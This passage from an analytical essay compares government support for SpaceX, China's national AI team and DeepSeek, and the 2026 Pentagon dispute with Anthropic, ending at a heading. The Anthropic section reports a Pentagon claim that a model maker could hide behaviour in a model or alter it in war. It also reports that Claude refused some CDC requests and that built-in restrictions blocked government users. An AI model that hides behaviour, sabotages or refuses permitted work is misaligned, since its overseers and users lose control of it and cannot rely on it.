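In 2014 SpaceX sued the Air Force over its decision to buy a large batch of rockets from ULA without competition. Under a settlement in January 2015, SpaceX dropped the case and the Air Force agreed to open more launches to competitors. A few months later the Air Force certified Falcon 9 to carry military satellites.

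In 2020 the Pentagon gave ULA the larger share of its next round of launches and SpaceX the smaller one, but ULA's new rocket, Vulcan, was years late. In 2025 SpaceX flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy missions in the military's main launch programme. ULA made only six launches in total that year, according to Black Enterprise. In May 2026 the Space Force awarded SpaceX contracts worth $6.45 billion (kamal, *SpaceX awarded $6.45B in Space Force contracts ahead of IPO*, 2026).

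ULA's history is strong evidence that state partnership is not enough for lasting dominance. ULA kept the military launch market only as long as the government kept competitors out. SpaceX's lawsuit got it permission to compete for that market, which was much less government help than ULA had received.

By then SpaceX was already doing well outside the military market. It made 6 of the 12 successful American launches in 2014, and by 2017 it had won 45% of the commercial launch contracts awarded worldwide. Military orders made SpaceX richer and probably sped up its growth, but they came too late to explain its rise.

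### Did SpaceX need NASA?

NASA's early money is stronger evidence than the military orders that government support helped SpaceX become dominant. When NASA awarded its cargo contract, SpaceX was nearly bankrupt during a financial crisis and had flown one small rocket successfully. Private investors might have rescued it, but they would have had to pay for a much larger rocket with no guaranteed customer. Without the contract, SpaceX would probably have gone bankrupt or needed years longer to build Falcon 9. This case is also more convincing than IBM's because NASA chose SpaceX before anyone could know that it would succeed.

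Yet Orbital also had development money and a cargo contract from NASA, and never came to dominate the launch market. The contracts may have kept both companies in the business, but they cannot explain why SpaceX got so far ahead of Orbital.

Much of that difference came from reusing rockets, which NASA's cargo programme had not required. SpaceX landed a Falcon 9 booster in December 2015 and was routinely reusing boosters by 2017. One has now flown 34 times. SpaceX also created its own demand for launches with Starlink, its satellite internet network.

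### SpaceX's lead and the state's share of its revenue

In 2025 SpaceX made 165 of the world's 320 attempted orbital launches, according to Jalopnik's *SpaceX Was Over Half Of All Orbital Rocket Launches Worldwide In 2025*. It carried 81% of the mass launched to orbit, 2,330 tonnes compared with 537 tonnes for everyone else, according to Kadoa's *SpaceX Launches More Mass to Orbit Than the Rest of the World* (2026).

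The figures for 2026 are less consistent. Kadoa puts SpaceX's total at 1,683 tonnes by 14 November, but a Russian-language report, *Аномалия в матрице* (2026), puts it at almost 2,000 tonnes by mid-October. The report puts SpaceX's share at about 80%, so there is no sign yet that its competitors are catching up.

Most of this cargo belongs to SpaceX itself. Of its 165 launches in 2025, 123 carried Starlink satellites. SpaceX made 42 of the 197 launches that did not, or about 21%. That is still a large share for one company, but far smaller than its share of all launches. Starlink's subscribers now give SpaceX a reason to fly often, as NASA once did. In 2025 the company's connectivity business, which is mostly Starlink, made an operating profit of $4.4 billion. The launch business lost $657 million after spending $3 billion on research for Starship, a much larger rocket.

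Phillips (2026) reports in *One Number From SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Disclosures Reveals Just How Fragile This Business* that the US government provided 20.9% of SpaceX's revenue in 2025. The prospectus was the first detailed public account of the company's finances, but its annual results go back only to 2023, so it gives no comparable figure for the early years, when NASA was SpaceX's most important customer.

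That figure understates how much the space and satellite businesses depend on the government. Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026) notes that the accounts include Musk's AI and social media companies, even for the years before SpaceX bought them. Those companies brought in $3.2 billion of the $18.7 billion total revenue in 2025. Without them, the government's share would have been about 25%, assuming that almost none of its money went to AI.

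### The threat to cancel SpaceX's contracts

In June 2025 President Trump and Musk, until recently his adviser, quarrelled in public over a budget bill. Trump suggested that the easiest way to save money would be to end government subsidies and contracts for Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would start decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft, but took this back within hours. Officials reviewed SpaceX's contracts but, according to press reports in July, decided that most were too important to NASA and the Pentagon to cancel.

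The government had no good replacement for SpaceX. Starliner was not ready to carry crews regularly, so without Dragon NASA would have had to rely on Russia to get its astronauts to the station. SpaceX also launched all five of NASA's crew and cargo missions to the station that year. In 2008 NASA could have dropped SpaceX with little harm to itself, and the company might not have survived. By 2025 cancelling the contracts would have cost SpaceX about a fifth of its revenue and seriously damaged NASA.

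SpaceX also has leverage because it uses the same launch sites and rockets for its own satellites as for its customers, and it says it may put its own payloads ahead of additional government contracts. NASA's launches are not getting much cheaper. *Reusable rockets are here so why is NASA paying more* gives an average price of $103 million for NASA's future Falcon 9 launches, compared with $107 million over the past decade. ULA has not won a contract from NASA's launch services programme since 2019, so SpaceX has little reason to pass on its savings from reusing rockets.

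Still, the dependence reversed only partly. SpaceX needs a federal licence to launch, and Starlink needs radio frequencies that regulators assign. The government can also pay to keep competitors in business. In April 2025 the Pentagon awarded future launches to ULA and Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, as well as to SpaceX. If the quarrel had lasted for years instead of ending quickly, the government might have moved to other suppliers despite the cost.

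### The merger with xAI

On 2 February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI, Musk's AI company, which makes the Grok models and owns the social network X. Nairametrics' *SpaceX revenue jumps 161% to $14.58 billion* (2026) values the deal at $1.25 trillion. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June at $135 each, but they were trading below that price by early August, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). In September SpaceX and other large AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord.

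AI is now SpaceX's largest business. Sriram (2026), in *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, reports that it brought in $7.6 billion of the company's $14.58 billion in third-quarter revenue. Most of the AI revenue came from renting computing capacity to other AI developers. SpaceX's own models have had less success than those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so its dominance in launch has not given it a similar position in frontier AI.

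Anthropic may now account for more of SpaceX's revenue than the US government does. It agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use about 325,000 AI chips. At the full rate, that is $3.75 billion a quarter, or about 25% of SpaceX's latest revenue. Either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice.

SpaceX hopes to connect the two businesses by putting data centres in orbit, where they could run on solar power. It expects to begin launching them as early as 2028. If computing were cheaper in orbit than on the ground, SpaceX's rockets could give it an advantage that other AI companies would struggle to match. But the plan depends on Starship, which flew its first revenue-generating mission only this year, according to Fakti.bg's *SpaceX beats expectations with $14.6 billion in revenue*. SpaceX warns in its prospectus that orbital computing may never be commercially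 viable.

### Where launch and AI differ

In 2008, a young rocket company had few ways to raise money, and the government was one of the few customers that could order many launches years in advance. Frontier AI companies have millions of private customers and far more willing investors. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX more for one month of computing than NASA spent on its entire cargo development programme, before adjusting for inflation. An early government order could therefore hardly matter as much to a leading AI company today as it did to SpaceX.

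NASA also knew exactly what it wanted to buy. It could check whether a capsule had delivered its cargo to the station, so milestones and a price were fairly easy to set. A fixed-price contract for AGI would be much harder to write, because nobody agrees on how to test for it or what it should cost.

Leads also last much longer in launch than in frontier AI. SpaceX claims that its first booster landing put it at least ten years ahead of the industry. That may be a little generous, but the lead in frontier AI has recently changed hands every couple of months. AI companies can learn from a rival's new model soon after its release, whereas a launch company trying to match Falcon 9 has to build factories and launch sites and then fly successfully many times.

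The US government found it hard to punish SpaceX in 2025 because it depended on the company for work that, for the most part, nobody else could do. Several American companies sell AI models of similar quality, so an AI company that quarrels with the president has much less protection unless its models do something the government needs and cannot get elsewhere.

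## China: chosen firms and unchosen leaders

When China's government named a "national team" of AI companies in 2017, it chose firms that already led their fields, whereas NASA had backed SpaceX while it was still unproven. Some of the Chinese firms are strong AI developers today. But DeepSeek, the company that made Chinese AI famous, developed outside the team with a hedge fund's money, and the state bought shares in it only after it had succeeded.

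### The national team

China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, made the first appointments. In February 2017 it put the search company Baidu in charge of a national laboratory for deep learning, with two Beijing universities as partners, according to China Daily's *Baidu to lead national AI effort* (2017). A month later the agency launched a shared platform that was to offer a large computing cluster and at least five petabytes of data within three years. According to Synced (2018), a technology publication, the agency chose Baidu, Tencent, iFlytek and CloudWalk to lead the work.

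The list usually called the national team came from the Ministry of Science and Technology that November. It had four companies, and SenseTime joined them in 2018. Each had to build an "open innovation platform" in one field, and the authorities opened part of the public sector to it. DigiChina's *Drafting China’s National AI Team for Governance* (2019), from a Stanford University project, describes what each company was to do and what it could use:

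| Company | Assigned field | Access from the state |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu | Self-driving cars | Places to test vehicles |
| Alibaba | City management | City infrastructure |
| Tencent | Medical imaging | Public medical data |
| iFlytek | Speech and language | The court system |
| SenseTime | Computer vision | Surveillance systems |

In return, the companies had to share data and software, help smaller firms use their platforms, and report to the ministry every year. iFlytek worked with the Shanghai courts on a system for handling cases. Such access is hard to buy because a company cannot get a city's court files or hospital scans from a private supplier.

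The ministry added ten companies in August 2019. They included the telecoms company Huawei, the camera maker Hikvision and the phone maker Xiaomi (Zhao, 2019, *China Adds Huawei, Hikvision to National AI Innovation Platform*). Xiaomi's field was the smart home, according to EqualOcean's *10 Companies Join China's National Open Platform for Next Generation AI*.

The team was not very exclusive. It had 15 members by then, many of which competed in each other's fields, and it remained open to applicants. The South China Morning Post's *China to boost its ‘national team’* reports that the industry ministry had a separate plan to support up to three companies in each of 17 priority areas, or up to 51 in total. Yicai Global's *Huawei, Xiaomi and Other Chinese Firms to Give Public Access* reports that members were supposed to be leaders in their fields already, so their later success is weak evidence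 that selection helped them. DigiChina thought similar platforms would probably have appeared without central planning.

The members have since had mixed success. Alibaba's Qwen models are among China's best, Xiaomi has become a serious AI developer, and Huawei makes the country's most important AI chips. Tencent is one of the largest outside investors in DeepSeek. Baidu did well in its assigned field and was running one of the world's largest robotaxi services by 2025, but it lost its early lead in language models. iFlytek and SenseTime still develop models, though neither is a leader. Both have had trouble buying American technology since October 2019, when the US government put them on a trade blacklist over the surveillance of minorities in Xinjiang.

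The ministry asked none of the original five to build a general-purpose model. It could hardly have known to, since Google researchers had published the design behind today's language models only that June. Frey's argument that planners do badly when nobody knows what will succeed fits this case better than it fits the French computer case.

### DeepSeek before the state invested

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023 and financed it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer. The ministry drew up its list before DeepSeek existed, so officials could not have included it, but the company needed neither a place on the list nor the public data that came with one. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model that it had reportedly trained with far less compute than its American rivals used.

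Official attention followed quickly. Liang attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang that January, and in February he was among the business leaders who met President Xi Jinping. Two state investors, the China Investment Corporation and the National Social Security Fund, had already approached DeepSeek, according to Euro2day's *H Αlibaba εξετάζει επένδυση στην DeepSeek*, a Greek summary of an American press report. DeepSeek was considering outside funding because it needed more chips and servers for its fast-growing user base, but it raised none for more than a year.

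The attention also brought restrictions. The press reported in March 2025 that DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports and that officials had advised leading AI researchers not to travel to the United States. Such limits help keep know-how in China, but they may make it harder to recruit people who want an international career.

Pressure to use Chinese chips seems to have hurt DeepSeek more. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the authorities had encouraged the company to train R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips. Technical problems stopped it from completing a training run, so it went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for inference, the computing a finished model does to answer users. The newspaper said this delayed the new model.

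DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, tuned for inference on a newer Ascend chip. It is less clear which chips the company used to train it. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese open models. The patterns suggest that the developers trained the models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. US officials had earlier accused DeepSeek and its competitor Moonshot of using Blackwell chips. If DeepSeek did use them, the pressure from Beijing has changed which chips the company's models run on more than which chips it trains them on.

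### The state as a shareholder

DeepSeek opened itself to outside investors in the spring of 2026. Rivals were hiring away its researchers, including Luo Fuli, who left to lead Xiaomi's model team, and Liang wanted to offer his staff shares with a market value. Tech Times' *China's State AI Fund Backs DeepSeek in Up-to-$4 Billion Round* (2026) reports that early accounts described a round of only $300 million at a $10 billion valuation. The round closed in June at more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), valuing the company at over $50 billion. Liang himself put in around 20 billion yuan.

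China's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund received special treatment. It invested directly, kept its voting rights and could sell when it liked, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*. All other investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, accept a five-year ban on selling, and do without votes. Reuters reported these terms but could not independently verify them. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time at a $50 billion valuation* (2026), which cites The Information, gives the same account of the fund's voting rights.

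A second round in the autumn raised 105.5 billion yuan, nearly $16 billion. World Journal's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄* puts the company's value after the round at 615.5 billion yuan. The new investors included the state-owned operators China Mobile and China Telecom. Some state investors did not take part because their rules barred them from joining the partnership, but public money still made up more than a fifth of the total. Investors in the round bought about 17% of the company, so a fifth of the round would correspond to a stake of about 3.5%.

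A stake that small gives the state little formal control. Liang still manages the partnership through a company in which he holds 99%. Most investors had almost no room to negotiate and received little information about the business. The national fund's votes matter mainly because they give officials an inside view of the company, which Tencent did not get despite investing much more. Beijing does not need shares to influence a Chinese company, as the travel limits and the pressure over chips had already shown.

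DeepSeek probably did not need the state's money. Investors wanted more shares in the second round than it had to sell, so private investors could have replaced the state ones. It also plans to list on Shanghai's technology exchange, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek doubles funding round to 100bn yuan as valuation holds steady*. The state's investment, made about 17 months after R1's release, therefore looks like the kind of partnership that follows success.

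### Funds, vouchers and cheap power

China's largest AI subsidies go to the industries that supply AI developers. The China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, raised $47 billion for its third phase in 2024 from the finance ministry, local governments and state banks. Meta.mk's *Вредноста на „ДипСик“ е проценета на 45 милијарди долари*, which relays a Financial Times report, says the fund's task is to invest in chipmaking equipment and materials. Earlier phases funded the chip manufacturer SMIC and the memory maker Yangtze Memory. In May 2026 the fund was in talks to lead DeepSeek's first funding round, which would have been the fund's first known investment in a developer of language models.

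The national AI fund that did get voting rights in DeepSeek is smaller, at $8.8 billion. Together, the two funds amount to less than a tenth of what four American technology companies planned to spend on capital projects in 2026.

Cities and provinces run their own government guidance funds, in which officials use public money to attract private investors and steer the total towards industries they want to develop. Zhipu, a Beijing company founded in 2019 that also calls itself Z.ai, has relied on local state investors more visibly than DeepSeek did. It raised 3 billion yuan in December 2024 from a group that included a state-backed investor from Beijing's technology district. In March 2025 it raised over 1 billion yuan more, partly from a fund of the city of Hangzhou, according to HotNews.ro's *Unul dintre „tigrii AI” chinezești obține o finanțare uriașă*. Cities hope such investments will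 benefit local businesses, and Zhipu said it would use the money partly to serve businesses in the surrounding province.

Computing vouchers are another local tool. A company uses one to pay part of its bill at a data centre, and the city reimburses the operator. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan (around $84 million) of them in July 2025. A voucher can make a difference to a start-up that rents a few hundred chips, but the entire programme is worth only about half a percent of DeepSeek's second funding round.

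Local governments also subsidise electricity. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several provinces were cutting power bills by up to half for large data centres, on condition that they used Chinese chips. These chips need more electricity than Nvidia's to do the same work. Part of the subsidy therefore only compensates companies for a cost that Beijing's chip policy creates.

### How American export controls shape the field

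Chinese AI companies can raise plenty of money, but they have trouble buying compute with it. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The first rule partly depended on how fast chips could exchange data, so Nvidia could comply by selling China versions with slower connections. A year later the department switched to performance density, roughly a chip's computing power relative to its size, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. The department also extended the controls to many more countries, because buyers there could have shipped the chips on to China.

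Chinese companies then rented the AI chips they could not buy. The 2023 rule barred exports of the chips to third countries for companies headquartered in China, but it was unclear whether renting counted. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, partly because data centres there served Chinese customers.

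On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close this route. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Anthropic, by comparison, rents about 325,000 AI chips from SpaceX alone. The rule counts connected data centres together, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), so companies cannot avoid the limit by dividing their work among them. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China".

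In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, an older but still powerful chip, directly to approved Chinese buyers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, including a 25% tariff and a cap on shipments to China at half the number sold to American customers. Ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, got American approval. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these and related chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, but in November it said it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why.

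Beijing itself held back many of the chips because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, while several of the largest internet companies had each received about 10,000. In May 2025 Washington had also warned that anyone who used Huawei's Ascend chips risked breaking American export law, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Both governments limit Chinese developers' access to American chips. Huawei now sells more AI chips in China than Nvidia does, but Chinese output is a fraction of American supply, and the chips are at least two generations behind.

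The controls help every American AI company against its Chinese rivals, without any contract or subsidy, but they do not help OpenAI against Anthropic or Moonshot against DeepSeek. As with the Navy's pressure on American Marconi, the government has had more influence on which country's companies can lead than on which company does. Some argue that the controls will backfire by giving Huawei a protected home market. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, warned that models around the world might one day run best on non-American hardware.

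### How far behind the Chinese models are

Chinese companies release most of the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that since January the best open models had been four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index, behind the best closed ones. Its data from that spring include these models:

| Company | In the national team by 2019? | Model | Score |
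|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (for comparison) | – | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 159.4 |
| Moonshot | No | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 151.6 |
| Alibaba | Yes | Qwen 3.6 Max (preview), April 2026 | 150.2 |
| Zhipu | No | GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 149.9 |
| DeepSeek | No | DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | 146.5 |

The three April models from China are too close to rank with confidence, since the margins of error are several points wide. DeepSeek's score is for the model before V4, so it understates the company's standing by April. But membership in the national team does not predict which company has the best model.

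Four months may be an underestimate. Epoch compares the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. According to Tech Times, the US government's testing centre put DeepSeek's V4-Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, using nine benchmarks, two of them private. Private tests matter because developers can tune a model to public ones, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Other tests can overstate it, according to the post, because people often test Chinese models through outside hosting companies that may run them badly.

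Newer figures also suggest a longer delay in some areas. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October 2026, and the gap on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly at about seven months. These figures cover narrower skills than the index, so they do not prove that the overall gap has grown, but they give no sign that it is closing.

A model that is several months behind can still be good enough to sell. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) concludes that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, but that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic rich. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each. DeepSeek charges about one thirty-fifth as much for text produced by V4-Pro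 as OpenAI charges for text produced by GPT-5.5.

No Chinese company has stayed ahead of the others for long. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek had the highest Chinese score in December 2025, but Moonshot had it by the following April. In October, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was the top open model on Epoch's cyber index. Open releases make a lead harder to keep. When DeepSeek publishes a way to handle long documents with much less memory, Alibaba and Moonshot can study the working model and use the same idea in their next models.

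### State support or private competition?

The argument that the state made Chinese AI strong is most convincing for chips and infrastructure. Private investors would probably not have financed SMIC for so long while it tried to catch up with foreign manufacturers, and without Chinese chips the American controls would hurt much more. Among the model developers, Zhipu is the best example. Public investors backed it before its models could compete with China's best, and by October 2026 it had the strongest open model on Epoch's cyber index. But private investors backed it too, so it is hard to know whether it would have failed without the cities' money.

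DeepSeek is the best evidence for private competition. One rich founder financed it until it was famous, and it became a leading Chinese AI company before the state owned any of it. Competition for staff then forced it to change how it paid people and helped persuade it to take outside investment. Low prices and frequent releases put competitive pressure on every other company, whether or not it had been in the national team.

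State support probably helps explain why China has several capable AI companies despite the chip controls, while private money and competition better explain which one leads at a given time. Britain and France each backed a single champion, ICL and Bull, whereas China has supported many competing firms. This has kept China from depending on one weak company, but it has not produced a dominant one either.

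A Chinese company may still need its government's support to become dominant. DeepSeek rose when it could still buy or rent American chips, which is becoming harder. If the November rule works, the strongest Chinese developers will depend more on Huawei and SMIC, which cannot supply everyone, and on Beijing's decisions about imports. Officials who decided which developer got scarce chips first would have far more influence over who leads than the ministry had with its list.

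## Anthropic and the Pentagon: a leading firm in conflict with its government

China's state investors bought into DeepSeek after it had succeeded. In the United States, the Pentagon has spent most of 2026 trying to remove Anthropic from its supply chain, yet that year Anthropic became the first of the leading AI model developers to list on Wall Street. This is the closest thing so far to a test of whether an AI company can rise without the state's favour, but it is imperfect because a court blocked the harshest measure and other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic.

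### A supplier with two conditions

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, from March 2025. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year contract worth up to $200 million.

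OpenAI, Google and xAI got contracts with the same ceiling, so the award gave Anthropic no advantage over its main American rivals. Anthropic did have a head start in classified work. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a Congressional Research Service brief by Harris and Cho, notes that Anthropic claimed in June 2024 to be the first company with frontier models on classified government networks.

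Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave its private customers. The military could use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not directly see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

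In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses", and in January Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He also thought that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not cover.

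The Pentagon said it wanted neither. WFMD, a Maryland radio station, quotes the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the department did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". If both sides meant what they said, they mostly disagreed about who had the authority to forbid a lawful use.

### The ban and the rivals' deals

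On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a formal finding that bars a supplier's products from defence work on security grounds. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both essential and a danger to national security. The Pentagon never used the Act against Anthropic.

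Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and added a much wider boycott, which barred any company that did business with the military from all commercial dealings with Anthropic, even those unrelated to defence. Taken literally, this covered Google and Amazon, which sell to the military and provide much of Anthropic's computing power.

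Hegseth signed formal designations under two laws on 3 March. The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies were already removing Claude from their systems. But the Pentagon was still negotiating. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the talks, emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here". The military also used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

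OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the ban. On 1 May the Pentagon announced that it would use models and services from several more companies on classified networks for "lawful operational use". Axios' *AI+ Government* counts seven of them, while Harris and Cho count eight, including Google and xAI. Anthropic was not among them, so it lost whatever advantage it had gained by being first on classified networks.

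### Judge Lin's ruling

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one against each designation. The California case went to Judge Rita Lin. On 26 March she temporarily blocked the designation challenged in that case, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's boycott.

The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memo by Michael. He argued that a language model is a black box and that its maker could hide unwanted behaviour in it or alter it during a war. The government pointed to three incidents. In 2025, Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. The third incident, according to Michael, took place in December, when Anthropic's leaders suggested the Pentagon could call them for permission if it needed an exception to one of the two limits.

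If Michael's account of the December meeting is right, the military had good reason to object, since a commander may not have time to call a supplier. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues more generally that a supplier able to withhold or change an important technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage.

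Lin found little in the record to support the Pentagon's fears. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon that he did not object to Claude's use in the operation. Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model after delivering it, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, which left its claim that it could not trust Anthropic.

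On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, the company had to show that its public criticism was protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech, and it said it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract terms in private. Lin disagreed, because the two limits had been in place for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude and gave Anthropic security clearances. Nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. She concluded that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic".

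Lin also found that the government should have given Anthropic a chance to respond before punishing it, and that Hegseth had exceeded his legal powers. The law he cited, Section 3252 of the military code, covers the risk that an adversary might sabotage a national security system. It does not let him stop contractors from doing unrelated business with a supplier. But Lin left the Pentagon free to buy its AI from another company.

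### The D.C. Circuit's decision

The second case went to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, which in April refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with the military's AI supply in wartime. So the Pentagon's own ban remained in force after Lin's injunction.

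The judges upheld the designation two to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its view of the risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked, and the two sides had argued over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an operation abroad. On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation.

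The two courts applied different laws. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which governed the second case, also covers a supplier that might "otherwise manipulate" a system. The majority took "manipulate" to mean arrange, operate or control, so Anthropic could be a risk without any bad intent. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" that the company acted with "noble intentions", but thought the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

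Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 law, like the older one, required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The designation was unlawful on that reading, because nobody had shown that Anthropic meant harm.

The two courts applied different laws, which explains much of the conflict between their rulings but not their disagreement about free speech. Both looked at what the same officials did in the same week, but Lin saw punishment for public criticism and the majority saw a failed contract negotiation. The majority is right that a buyer can reject terms it dislikes. That right would have justified ending the contract, but Hegseth went much further.

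The majority's reading could also apply to nearly every AI company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after delivery. The court thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates, which is also true of its competitors. If the ruling stands, the Pentagon will have wide discretion over which AI companies can do defence work.

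On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic argued the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach any government contractor. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) writes that the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

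For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' Pentagon work. Other agencies can use Claude, and so can contractors in their other work. On 20 November, Michael said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The restrictions he described go beyond the two limits in the court record.

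### Why Fable 5 went offline

Meanwhile, other parts of the government wanted more of Anthropic's technology. In April, after briefing senior officials, the company gave about 50 partners access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Within weeks, the press reported that NASA and the National Security Agency were using it. Lin cited this as evidence that the government did not really regard Anthropic as a saboteur.

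On 9 June Anthropic released two successors. It gave Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks and infrastructure, and released Fable 5, a similar model with more safeguards, to the public. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic then cut off every customer, presumably because it could not quickly check each user's nationality. It restored the models after the department lifted the order on 30 June.

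Anthropic took Fable 5 offline itself, but only because of a government order. Simple News Channel's *White House’s Anthropic move jolts Congress back into the AI debate* (2026) attributes the order to cybersecurity concerns, which differ from the Pentagon's complaint. It also reports that several members of Congress were shocked and that officials had not yet formally briefed them. It is unclear exactly what officials feared Fable 5 could do, or what had changed by the end of June.

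The Commerce Department's order went further than the Pentagon's decision to stop buying from Anthropic, because it in effect stopped the company from selling its best models to anyone. The interruption lasted only 18 days, but that is more than a third of the seven weeks a company typically spends at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index. If the order had lasted a year and applied only to Anthropic, customers would probably have moved to OpenAI or Google, and private capital could not have made up for the loss of permission to sell.

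### What the conflict cost Anthropic

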